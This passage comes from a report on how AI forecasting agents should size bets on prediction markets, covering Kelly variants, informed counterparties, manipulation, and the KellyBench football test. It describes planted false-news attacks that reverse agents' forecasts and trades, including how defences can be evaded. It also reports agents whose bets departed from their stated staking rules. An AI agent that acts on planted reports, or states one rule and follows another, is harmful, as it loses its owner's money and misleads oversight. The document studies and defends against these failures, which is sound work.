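However, the guarantee covers expected profit in dollars, not growth. It still holds if the owner multiplies every position by the same number, so an agent can use the rule to divide its money among bets but not to decide how much of the bankroll to risk. Gu and colleagues do not address how to make that decision.

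### Proper betting with AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested the rules on 94,453 forecasts of events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The forecasts came from 18 forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The simulation used real buying and selling prices but assumed that the bets did not move them. Five forecasters beat the market's Brier score by a statistically significant margin, and all five made money with the quadratic rule. One version of GPT-5.5 also made money, although its Brier score was worse than the market's. Of the other 12, 11 had returns indistinguishable from zero and one lost money.

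The table shows six of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The return on equal bets comes from the quadratic rule's return and the difference between the two returns, and w comes from the score advantage and the divergence.

| Model | Return, quadratic rule | Return, equal bets | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (second prompt) | +38.9% | +8.6% | 0.72 |
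| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0% | +2.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7% | +4.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 (second prompt) | +16.8% | +3.8% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2% | −2.5% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −6.8% | −3.5% | −0.07 |

For the top three models, the quadratic rule's advantage over equal bets is well outside the margin of error. Larger disagreements with the price justified larger bets, as they should when w is high. The values of w are uncertain, because a few profitable disagreements can account for much of a model's return.

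Kelly betting produced much more extreme results, losing the entire bankroll for 17 of the 18 models and gaining about 1,250% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Gu and colleagues resampled the events, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from losing nearly everything to gaining about 220 million percent. They explain that Kelly compounds the bankroll, so one badly wrong forecast can wipe out all earlier gains.

Their Kelly formula may have made this worse. It sets the stake on either side of a contract at |p − q|/(1 − q) of the bankroll, with borrowing if the result exceeds the whole bankroll. That is correct for "yes" bets, but for "no" bets the divisor should be q. If a contract costs 95 cents (q = 0.95) and the agent puts the probability of "yes" at 85% (p = 0.85), the correct stake on "no" is 10.5% of the bankroll, while the printed formula gives 200%. A simulation that used this formula would show little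 about how correctly computed Kelly stakes perform. The comparison with equal bets does not have this problem.

Gu and colleagues also simulated forecasters who beat or trailed the market by a fixed margin. The quadratic rule earned the most for those who beat it. The log rule lost the least for those who trailed it, because its bets increase more slowly as the gap between the forecast and the market price grows. An owner who knows that an agent's bets lose money under every rule should not bet.

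In the live test, Gemini 3 started with $200 and traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours it updated its forecasts and adjusted its holdings towards the quadratic rule's positions. It placed 396 orders, of which 236 were matched with a counterparty. It finished with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%, or 24% without the three best and three worst trades.

The test shows that an agent can carry out the rule at real prices with small sums. It provides little evidence about the rule's merits, because no second account used a different staking rule on the same forecasts. The researchers also excluded some kinds of market in advance, such as bets on what a public figure will say, and separately dropped one market whose rules were unclear.

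### Betting on the worst case

Distributionally robust Kelly replaces the single forecast with a set of probabilities that might be true. Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, choose the bet with the highest worst-case growth rate over that set.

Suppose an agent betting on a single yes/no contract is sure only that the probability of "yes" lies between a lower limit and an upper limit. For any stake on "yes", the agent's growth rate rises with that probability, so the worst case is the lower limit, and the best stake for that case is full Kelly calculated from the lower limit. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) shows that a Kelly bettor stays out exactly when no available bet has a positive expected profit, so the best stake on "yes" is zero if the lower limit is no higher than the price. A bet on "no" uses the upper limit in the same way, so an agent whose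 range includes the price doesn't bet.

At a price of 50 cents, an agent that estimates a probability of 60%, give or take five points, stakes 10% of its bankroll, which is the full Kelly stake for 55%, the low end of its range. If the range is ten points either way, the low end matches the price and the agent stakes nothing.

With more than two outcomes and fair prices, the least favourable probabilities are those in the set closest to the market's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) covers the case where every outcome has the same odds. The bettor should then use the most evenly spread distribution in the set. If it knows only that the first of three horses has at least a 50% chance, it should bet as if the chances were 50%, 25% and 25%.

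If the true probabilities are in the set, the bankroll's expected growth is never negative. When the forecast is right, though, the bankroll grows more slowly than it would under ordinary Kelly betting. Sun and Boyd simulated a race with 20 horses and bets on which horses would finish in the first two. They let each probability differ from the forecast by up to 26% of the forecast value.

| | Growth if the forecast is right | Growth in the worst case |
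|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 4.3% | −2.2% |
| Robust Kelly | 2.2% | +0.7% |

The set is hard to choose. If it is too wide, the agent never bets, and if it is too narrow, the guarantee doesn't apply. Because of the selection effect, a range that looks safe across all forecasts is too narrow for the bets the rule selects. For example, if every price is exactly right and the agent's typical error is five points, an agent using a range of ten points either way still bets on about 5% of markets, and all of those bets are mistakes.

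Robust Kelly subtracts a fixed number of points from the gap between forecast and price, while fractional Kelly keeps a fixed share of it. Suppose half of every gap is real, the price is 50 cents and the robust rule uses a range of five points either side of the forecast. With a gap of four points, the robust rule places no bet, although two of the points are real. With a gap of 20 points, it bases the stake on 15 points when only 10 are real, so the stake is one and a half times the right amount. The rule is more useful when the owner has separate reasons to doubt a particular forecast, such as sparse data, and can widen the range for that bet alone. Metel's robust rule for Japanese horse races worked similarly, using the regression's uncertainty about each horse.

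### Rules that need no forecast

*Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996) describes a rule, dating from 1991, that uses only past results. It works as if the bankroll were divided equally among a very large number of managers, who each keep a different fixed share of their money in the bet and never transfer money to one another. In practice, the agent has one account and stakes the average of the managers' shares, weighted by how much money each manager would have by then.

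The final bankroll is the average of all the managers' final bankrolls. The best manager's money grows exponentially faster than that of managers far from the best share, so the average eventually grows almost as fast as the best manager's money. In *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, Cover and Ordentlich prove that for a version that gives extra weight to the extreme shares, the final bankroll after n repetitions of one yes/no bet is at least the best manager's divided by 2√(n + 1). This holds for every sequence of results, even one that an opponent chooses. They also show that simple bets of the kind Kelly studied are the hardest case, with a shortfall close to the bound. Each additional asset multiplies the shortfall by roughly √n.

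For even-money bets, Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, give a rule that needs only a running count. Before flip t, the bettor stakes

(heads so far − tails so far)/t

of the bankroll on heads, or on tails if the number is negative. After six heads and three tails, for example, it stakes 30% on heads. Its final bankroll is at least that of the best fixed stake, chosen with hindsight, divided by 2√T, where T is the number of flips. The rule has no settings to tune, and *Online Learning* (2019) extends it to bets that can win or lose any part of the stake.

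Rules with these guarantees are slow to make money. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100, a Kelly bettor who knew the probability ends with 7.5 times the starting sum, while the coin-betting rule leaves 60% of the starting sum. If heads come up 50 times instead, the rule leaves 8%, compared with 100% for a bettor who stayed out. After 300 flips with 60% heads, $25 grows to about $480 under the rule and about $10,500 under Kelly. The next table assumes that the share of heads exactly matches the true probability.

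| Chance of heads | Flips for Kelly to double the bankroll | Flips for coin betting to recover its starting sum |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34 | about 130 |
| 55% | 138 | about 700 |
| 53% | 385 | about 2,300 |

O'Sullivan and Edelman, in *Adaptive Universal Portfolios*, also report poor early growth from Cover's rule and design a variant to improve it. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), which uses these rules to set prediction intervals, gives a tighter bound, but this lowers the largest possible shortfall after 100 bets only slightly, from a factor of about 20 to about 18.

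A fixed stake is also a weak benchmark for a prediction-market agent. The agent bets on different questions at different prices, and a rule that always stakes the same share on "yes" can profit only from a bias shared by all the contracts.

An owner can apply Cover's rule more usefully to the multiplier in fractional Kelly. Betting a share λ of the Kelly stake is the same as keeping a share λ of the money in a full-Kelly account and the rest in cash, then restoring that split after each bet. Each of Cover's managers can therefore use a different multiplier between 0 and 1. This extends the method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, which has two accounts, one in cash and one betting full Kelly.

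Used this way, the rule costs much less. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 even-money bets with full-Kelly stakes of 10%, and half of each gap is real. Under the small-edge approximation, full Kelly and holding cash both typically leave the agent with its starting sum, half Kelly with about 3.5 times as much, and the average over all multipliers with about 2.5 times. The owner gets about 70% of the best result without knowing in advance that half was the right multiplier. The cost is small because results differ much less between multipliers than between the coin-betting rule's possible stakes, which range from everything on heads to everything on tails.

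### Forecasts that make different mistakes from the market

Another approach changes how the forecasting model is trained. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, argue that a bettor can make steady profits with a model that is less accurate than the market, provided its errors are largely uncorrelated with the market's. They therefore train the model to predict outcomes while keeping that correlation low.

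This works because a bookmaker has to quote a price on every match, while bettors can choose which prices to accept. Suppose an event has a true probability of 55%, a price of 50 cents and a forecast of 80%. The forecast is five times as far from the truth as the price is, but a bettor who always stakes $1 still earns an average of 10 cents per bet. A full-Kelly bettor would stake 60% of the bankroll each time, and the bankroll would shrink by about 15% per bet. A model of this kind therefore needs small fixed stakes or a heavily reduced Kelly multiplier.

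If an agent's typical error is twice the market's, w rises from zero to one fifth when the correlation between their errors falls from 0.5 to zero. Training can therefore make a forecast worth betting on without making it more accurate. Adding random noise would also lower the correlation, but it could not make a worthless forecast useful, so the owner needs to measure w itself, on events the training did not use.

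The method assumes that prices contain errors a model can learn and that those errors last. Hubáček and Šír also leave the bookmaker's margin out of most of their calculations, though it could easily exceed the edge of a forecast that should get a weight of one fifth. Showing a language-model agent the market price may work against the method's aim. In JockeyBench, most programs written by models that could see the odds kept the market's ranking of the horses.

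### Hedging with options

*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) studies an investor who misjudges how far a share price moves. In the model, the price rises or falls by a fixed factor in each period. The investor can also trade put options, which pay out when the price falls below an agreed level.

If the investor's estimates are right, the best Kelly portfolio with options has the same payoffs as the best one without them. A portfolio that buys enough options grows faster than plain Kelly if actual price moves are larger than estimated, and one that sells options does better if they are smaller. Because the investor doesn't know which way the error goes, Lillo and colleagues put part of the money in each kind of portfolio. As with Cover's managers, the total eventually grows at the rate of the better one. In their simulations, five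 periods were too few for this to happen at every size of error, but 300 were enough.

They conclude that the method fully eliminates estimation risk. This holds only for long-run growth in this model, where the option prices contain the same mistake about price moves as the investor's estimate. The extra growth comes from trading at those wrong prices. The simulations also test only errors in the size of the moves and keep the probability of a rise at its true value of one half. The method is therefore more relevant to an agent that trades shares than to one that trades yes/no contracts. A yes/no contract always pays $1 or nothing, so the agent's main error is in the probability.

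### What each rule needs to know

Each of these rules requires the owner to know something about the agent or the market. Even the coin-betting rule profits only if one side keeps winning more often than the odds imply. The table shows what each rule relies on instead of a correct forecast, and how an owner could check it.

| Rule | What the owner must know | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proper betting | A score on which the agent beats the market | Score sealed forecasts against prices |
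| Robust Kelly | A range that contains the true probability | Compare forecasts with results on the selected bets |
| Coin betting | That one side wins too often, and that there will be many bets | Count past results at similar odds |
| Cover's rule applied to the multiplier | That some multiplier between 0 and 1 is profitable | Estimate w, or start with small sums |
| Decorrelated forecasts | That the market makes lasting errors that the model does not share | Estimate w on events not used in training |
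| Two option portfolios | That options are mispriced, though not in which direction | Compare option prices with later price moves |

For an agent that trades yes/no contracts, Cover's rule applied to the multiplier requires the least advance knowledge. An owner with a long record could instead estimate w directly and avoid the cost of learning the multiplier while betting.

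## Sizing bets against a counterparty that can exploit the agent

An agent's random forecasting errors partly cancel out over many bets, but not when the counterparty can choose which bets to accept. A trader who knows more than the agent will trade mostly when the agent is wrong, which economists call adverse selection. This can hurt even an agent whose forecasts are calibrated given the market price, so it adds to the selection effect that the agent's own betting rule creates.

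Some opponents gain an advantage from better information about the event. Others have no special information but have learned how the agent errs, for example that it overrates long shots. Still others cause the agent's errors by planting false evidence for it to read.

### How informed sellers change the odds

Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to many events whose "yes" contracts cost 50 cents. Half of these events have a 75% chance and the other half 45%, so the agent is right on average. If it can buy "yes" on all of them, its full-Kelly stake of 20% of its bankroll is correct. Now suppose some sellers know which events are which and sell "yes" only on the 45% events, while the other sellers offer it on every event.

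| Share of sellers who are informed | True chance, averaged over the bets the agent gets | Right stake on "yes" | Growth per bet at a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | +2.0% |
| Half | 55% | 10% | 0.0% |
| Four fifths | 50% | 0% | −2.0% |
| All | 45% | 0% | −4.1% |

The agent's sealed forecasts are equally good in every row. The owner has to re-estimate the weight w from only the bets that a seller accepted, because estimating it over all of these events gives w = 1, which appears to justify full Kelly.

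Language models don't reliably allow for this. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) had models bid in sealed auctions for an item worth the same to every bidder, but each had only a rough estimate of that value. The highest bidder has usually overestimated, so a careful bidder bids well below its estimate, and even lower when there are more rivals. The winning models lost 2.54 units on average against three rivals and 5.55 against six.

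Better information doesn't always lead to profit, though. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained over a price when only one of them knew the relevant values. The informed copies were often dishonest and the uninformed ones mildly credulous, but the informed copies also made softer opening offers and conceded more, so they gained nothing. A trader on an exchange, however, can accept a mistaken price without negotiating.

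### Why a smaller stake is not enough

In the last row of the table, the agent believes 60%, the truth is 45%, and the odds are even.

| Stake | Share of bankroll | Growth per bet | Typical bankroll left after 50 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 20% | −4.1% | 13% |
| Half Kelly | 10% | −1.5% | 47% |
| Quarter Kelly | 5% | −0.6% | 73% |
| No bet | 0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Each dollar staked loses 10 cents on average, whatever Kelly multiplier the agent uses. Quarter Kelly only slows the loss. It takes about 325 bets to do the damage that full Kelly does in 50, and an opponent who has found a profitable mistake has good reason to keep offering the bet.

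Fractional Kelly can't fix this because it only moves the agent's estimate of 60% towards the price of 50%, while the true probability is 45%. The weight w on these bets is −0.5, which is outside fractional Kelly's range of 0 to 1. An agent that knew the true probability would stake 10% of its bankroll on "no", but an agent that only suspects its counterparty is better informed should not bet.

### Who loses to whom on prediction markets

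Hours before American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a Polymarket user bet $32,000 that he would be out of power by the end of the month. GBH's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026) puts the profit at more than $400,000, which implies an average price of about 7 cents per "yes" share. At that price, an agent that thought the chance was 3% would have bet 57% of its bankroll on "no" under full Kelly, or 14% under quarter Kelly, and lost the entire stake.

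GBH could not tell whether the trader was lucky or had inside information. Prosecutors later charged an American soldier with using non-public information to make over $400,000 on the capture, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026).

Bets like this seem to be concentrated in a few kinds of market. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* covers bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. Of all these bets, 14% won, about what the prices implied, but in military and defence markets 52% won. Traders on the other side of those military and defence bets paid at least 65 cents per contract and won 48% of the time, so they lost at least a quarter of their money if the bets were similar in size. Many of the bets may concern the same few events, which makes the 52%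 less certain than the number of bets suggests. Even so, an owner would have good reason to keep an agent out of military and defence markets.

Inside information explains only part of who wins. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Based on how the most successful accounts traded, they think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits. Successful traders were mostly makers, who post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders were takers, who accept offers already posted.

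The same division appears on Kalshi, where the Roosevelt Institute estimates that takers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, or about 1.8% of the volume traded. The institute treats all takers as ordinary users, which is a rough approximation because professionals also accept offers. Profits were even more concentrated in Polymarket's markets on the American midterm elections, where the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the total, about $23 million, and more than half of accounts lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

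In the sample studied in *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), 91.4% of the persistent makers' profit came when contracts settled, rather than from the difference between their buying and selling prices. The contracts they held paid out, so the takers on the other side had made the worse bets.

An agent can't profit just by posting offers, because anyone with fresher news can accept an offer that has gone out of date. A Bloomberg analysis carried by The Edge Singapore found that high-volume accounts had made $131 million on Polymarket since the start of 2025, while less active traders had lost the same amount. The researcher Della Vedova found that trading bots did well by entering markets earlier rather than predicting outcomes better. A language model that spends several minutes reading before it bets will often choose from the offers that faster traders left behind.

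A bettor who loses has not necessarily lost to someone better informed. Buyers of long shots on Polymarket lose at every level of experience, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) leaves open whether they lose because sellers are better informed or because of their own beliefs and preferences. An agent that copies their bets loses money in either case.

### Opponents who study the agent or move the result

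In January 2026 a trader anticipated the fixed rule that bots on Polymarket were following, which had them keep selling one side of a short-term contract on the cryptocurrency XRP as its price rose. The trader made $233,000, according to CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity*. An AI agent with a published staking formula and a familiar language model may be just as predictable. If many people run the same agent, an opponent who learns how it bets can profit from all of them.

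A counterparty can also manipulate the outcome the agent is betting on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines Polymarket contracts on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over five minutes, using more than 60 million trades. It looks for bursts of bitcoin trading that push the price across the threshold just before a contract settles. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that about 821 of the contract's 243,000 traders took $8.2 million in the affected periods and broke even in the rest. Ordinary users bore 93% of the losses.

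The researchers selected those 821 traders partly because they profited in the affected periods, so their profit there is unsurprising. But the traders only broke even in other periods, which suggests they had no general talent for predicting bitcoin. An agent could forecast bitcoin accurately up to the last few seconds and still lose to them.

### Proebsting's paradox

A counterparty can also get a Kelly bettor to stake a very large amount by improving its offer in steps. The computer scientist Todd Proebsting raised the problem in an email to Thorp, and Zambrano (2014) analyses it in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*.

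A bettor with $100 believes that an event has a 50% chance. At odds of 2 to 1, the Kelly stake is $25. After the bettor has placed this bet, the counterparty offers 5 to 1 on the same event. If the event fails, the bettor will have $75 less any new stake. If it happens, the bettor will have $150 plus five times the new stake. Writing f for the new stake as a share of the original bankroll, the bettor maximises

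½ ln(0.75 − f) + ½ ln(1.5 + 5f).

The slope is zero when 1.5 + 5f = 5(0.75 − f), which gives f = 22.5% and brings the total at risk to $47.50. If the counterparty had offered 5 to 1 from the start, the Kelly stake would have been $40. The bettor seems to be staking more because they bet some of the money at worse odds.

A bettor who has staked $25 of $100 at 2 to 1 becomes poorer when the odds improve to 5 to 1. The old bet wins $50 or loses $25. At the new odds, a $12.50 bet would win $62.50 or lose $12.50, which is $12.50 better in both cases. Holding the old bet is therefore equivalent to having lost $12.50 and starting again with $87.50. If the bettor gives the event a 50% chance, the Kelly stake at 5 to 1 is 40% of that $87.50, or $35, which leaves $52.50 if the event fails. The bettor reaches the same position by keeping the old bet and staking another $22.50 at the new odds, for a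 total stake of $47.50 from the original $100.

The formula is consistent, and the bettor's mistake was to take the 2-to-1 bet without considering that a better offer might follow. If the bettor had known there was an even chance of a later offer at 5 to 1, the best stake at 2 to 1 would have been zero.

Thorp extended the example to offers of 2 to 1, 4 to 1, 8 to 1 and so on. Each time, the bettor stakes a quarter of the remaining cash. After five offers, 76% of the bankroll is at risk, and after ten, 94%, all on one event with a 50% chance of failing. A counterparty who made these offers on a fair coin would still lose money on average, since the bettor's bankroll would grow 58-fold if the event happened after ten offers.

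The bettor does worse when the odds rise in smaller steps. Zambrano proves that a counterparty can choose a series of offers that puts nearly the whole bankroll at risk while keeping expected growth as close to zero as it likes. If the odds rise gradually from evens to b to 1, the bettor ends with √b times the bankroll after a win and 1/√b times after a loss. At 100 to 1, the bettor ends with ten times the bankroll or a tenth of it, so expected growth is zero. A bettor offered 100 to 1 at once would stake 49.5% of the bankroll and expect very high growth.

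The counterparty profits from this series on average only if the event's true chance is below about 9%. But a counterparty who keeps raising the odds may well know that the chance is that low, while the bettor in the paradox keeps estimating it at 50%.

Fractional Kelly lowers the bettor's probability estimate as the odds improve, but too slowly. A half-Kelly bettor's estimate of 50% falls to 33% at odds of 5 to 1, and it never falls below 25%, however long the odds become. Zambrano shows that the same series of offers can exploit fractional Kelly bettors, and proposes a rule under which the bettor grows pessimistic much faster as the odds improve. This limits the bettor's total stake, whatever offers come.

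The same thing can happen on an exchange without anyone planning it. Suppose an agent believes a contract has a 60% chance of paying out, buys at 50 cents, and tops up to the full Kelly position each time the price falls by ten cents. By the time the price is 20 cents, it has spent 62% of its original bankroll on the contract, compared with 50% if it had first seen the contract at that price. If the price fell because other traders had learned something, each drop was a sign that the agent was wrong, and it responded by buying more.

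### False news

Forecasting agents search the news before they bet, so an opponent can try to change the forecast. Zhang and Stadie tested this in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), using 183 questions about shares and 308 from prediction markets and a forecasting benchmark. For each question, they wrote one false news report favouring a direction chosen in advance and added it to the closed archive of real news that the forecasting systems searched.

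When the researchers made sure that a simple forecaster read the false report, the forecaster reversed 82% of the share forecasts that had pointed the other way and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. When the share forecasts were rerun without the false report, 17% reversed, so some of the changes were noise. All the models tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, were vulnerable.

Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, including AIA Forecaster, from their published descriptions. These systems run many searches. On the share questions, they found the false report in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a forecaster that searched once, but they gave it less weight among everything else they read. On political questions, when AIA Forecaster did its own searching, it still reversed 63% of the forecasts that opposed the report.

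An owner who checked only average accuracy would miss the problem. On the share questions, the simple forecaster was right 48% of the time without the false reports and 52% with them. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the report pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The forecaster had adopted the report writers' opinions. Those writers were guessing, but a real opponent could choose events whose likely outcome it already knows.

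When the researchers planted two false reports that contradicted each other, the models usually noted the conflict, but the median share forecast was still 1.9 times as large as it was without the reports. A staking rule that treats a larger predicted return as a larger edge would have raised the stake.

Other studies find effects of different sizes, partly because they measure different things:

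| Study | What the false items changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lu (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion* | Forecasts by small open models on 500 resolved questions | One article moved 56% of forecasts across the 50% line; five moved 69–73% |
| Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes* | Buy, sell or hold decisions on 15 American shares | 62% of decisions changed |
| AutoRedTrader, as told in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) | Trades by an agent given false financial news | 26.7% of false items changed the trade |

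With five false news articles, the Brier score of the forecasters in Lu's study rose from 0.18 to 0.37. This is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

Wang and Saxena's trading agent also chose its own stakes. A typical false news item led it to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. Their main results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, but the newer GPT-5 was no better at resisting the most effective kind of false report. Instructions hidden in the text, which most security tests check for, changed only 14% of decisions. The agent usually ignored orders that conflicted with its task, but it acted on false news because its task was to trade on news.

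Few of these studies measure money lost over time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey, describes one in which altered headlines on a single day lowered a trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 points at worst. *TradeTrap* (2025) gave two agents false news during a simulated month of trading. The agent that could change its strategy freely overreacted and did not fully recover. The other followed a fixed procedure, spread its money over many shares, and ended close to where it would have been without the false news. One month with two agents is weak evidence, but one would expect limits on position size to produce this difference.

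### Defences and their weaknesses

The most direct defence is to treat an offer as evidence about the event. In the table of informed sellers, an agent that knows half the sellers are informed should lower its estimate from 60% to 55% as soon as someone agrees to sell, and stake 10% of its bankroll instead of 20%. Professional traders already appear to do something similar by following the bets of likely insiders, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*.

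It is hard to know how much an offer reveals. As *Never Go Full Kelly* points out, a bettor who knows only that someone will bet at 20% has to guess what information lies behind the number. The price may also reflect very little money. *Gambling on Democracy* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) found that 87% of the congressional-race markets it examined held under $10,000, so a modest bet could move the odds. If an agent defers to prices in such markets, an opponent could also mislead it by moving the price.

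Exposure caps limit the loss from a false report even when the agent believes it. Wang and Saxena suggest capping how much a single decision can change a position. A 5% cap would have cut their agent's typical order from $16,000 to $1,000.

The cap should apply to an event as a whole, because an election may have a dozen contracts that all lose together. It should also count the money spent rather than the position's current value. A 40% cap on current value would never have stopped the agent that kept buying as the price fell from 50 to 20 cents. That agent had spent 62% of its original bankroll, but at the final price its position was worth only 38% of that bankroll.

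A cap per source covers all the bets that depend on the same report or feed, since one false story can move an agent's forecasts on several events. A cap per counterparty stops one opponent from repeating a profitable bet. Many exchanges don't show who is on the other side of a bet, so the owner would have to cap total losses in each kind of market instead.

Caps also reduce the profit on good bets. If the agent's 60% is right and the price is 50 cents, a 5% cap lowers growth from 2.0% to 0.9% a bet. A cap on single bets also doesn't limit total losses. In the 45% example, a 5% stake is quarter Kelly, and the agent still loses 27% of its bankroll over 50 bets. The owner therefore also needs a limit on cumulative losses, at which the agent stops betting until someone has examined its bets.

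For large stakes, the owner can require independent evidence, meaning reports from separate origins, such as an official record and a journalist who has checked it. Having several articles is not enough, because Lu's forecasters did worse with five false articles than with one. An agent could also recompute its forecast with each source removed in turn and stake no more than the least favourable forecast justifies, much as robust Kelly sizes a bet for the worst case in a range.

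Zhang and Stadie tested a related method, in which separate runs of the forecaster each searched a different part of the archive and the system reported the median forecast. One false report could then reach only one run, and reversals fell from 82% to 14%. A filter that asked the model to remove suspicious passages reduced reversals from 74% to 23%, but it also removed 34% of the genuine passages. Models cannot verify news from after their training ended, which makes invented events hard to distinguish from true ones. An opponent who adapted could get past either defence, and a more persistent one could get past both together. Splitting the archive also requires control over the search index, which an agent searching the open web doesn't have.

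Requiring confirmation makes the agent miss some good bets even when no one is trying to exploit it. Real news often appears in one place first, and the price has usually moved by the time a second source confirms it.

Finally, the agent must be able to decline a bet. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found that the weakest models they tested accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, against at most 0.6% for stronger models. They recommend automatically checking that a contract is profitable. Betting code can do the same, but it will use the agent's own probability, so it will catch arithmetic errors but not a wrong probability. Professionals decline for broader reasons. *Who Aggregates Information?* notes that makers on Polymarket sharply reduce their offers when a five-minute contract is about to close and the result is still in doubt, which is when a sudden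 push could decide it.

An agent's doubts need to affect its stake directly. AIA Forecaster has a supervising model that reviews the other models' forecasts, and in 29% of the runs with a false report it noted that the story had only one source or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the forecast only when it was highly confident in its own, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. The owner of a betting agent could use ordinary code to set the stake to zero whenever the supervisor raises such a doubt. The agent would then miss some good bets on genuine news, and false reports that raised no doubts would still influence its bets.

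## Checking that an agent carries out its staking rule

An agent can explain why it should bet a quarter of the Kelly stake and then place a different bet, so its owner has to check the orders as well as the rule. KellyBench, the football-betting test, gives the most detailed evidence of how agents' bets differ from their stated rules. Unlike JockeyBench, it leaves the whole process to the agent, which must build a forecasting model, choose a staking rule and place each bet.

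### A season of football betting

Grady and colleagues simulated the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League over 120 matchdays. On each matchday, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' closing odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. Afterwards it receives the results and new player statistics, which it can use to update its model. Over the season, its rewards for log growth add up to the logarithm of the ratio of its final bankroll to its starting bankroll.

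The agent must bet at least once per matchday, though a penny is enough. Because of the 5.3% margin in the odds, an agent that bets without useful information loses about 5% of the money it stakes.

Five models from early 2026 each went through the season five times, starting with £220. The last column of the table shows how far their forecasts trailed the market's in average log score on the bets they placed.

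| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Average number of bets | Log-score shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | 0.080 |

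Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost the whole bankroll. Luck strongly influenced the profitable runs. In GPT-5.4's best run, a single £8.64 bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa, at net odds of 9 to 1, earned slightly more than the run's entire profit. A human with two years' experience of football models finished the same season 5.1% ahead, but made only 39 bets. A series like this had a 38% chance of losing money, according to that bettor's own probabilities.

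### Stakes that did not match the plan

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but nine of the 25 runs placed bets without using the Kelly rule or any other principled way of sizing them. Seven had written Kelly code that they never called.

Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes. It then sent about 50 garbled commands in a row, one of which bet £251 on the match between Burnley and Luton. That was 98% of its bankroll, which had been about 16% above its starting value, and the run ended in bankruptcy. In another run, the same model calculated a Kelly stake for its last bet but bet everything instead.

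Other runs had less obvious faults. One Gemini run calculated its stakes from a fixed bankroll of £200 instead of the current balance, so they didn't grow after gains or shrink after losses. It was the only Gemini run that made money. A second placed 13 bets at once on the second matchday, staking 38% of its bankroll in total. A third relaxed its threshold until it accepted bets on which it expected to lose 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 did apply a multiplier of 0.15 to 0.25, but its minimum bet of £2 to £5 often overrode the formula.

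An agent whose forecasts were badly wrong lost money even when it carried out the rule correctly. Before the opening match, one Claude run gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The odds implied 12.5%. The code correctly calculated the quarter-Kelly stake as 8% of the bankroll and added smaller bets on a draw and on a low-scoring match. All three bets lost, which cost the run 12.7% of its bankroll on the first day.

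Stakes can also follow the wrong quantity. In the World Cup test, Ding and colleagues compared the models' virtual stakes, of up to $100 a match, with each model's confidence and with its believed advantage over the market. Grok's stakes correlated strongly with its confidence (0.85) but only weakly with its believed advantage (0.13). Ding and colleagues call this Kelly-like, but a Kelly bettor stakes nothing on even a strong favourite if the market rates it just as highly. Gemini staked $84 on average, which left little room to bet more when it saw a bigger advantage.

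### How much of the loss came from staking

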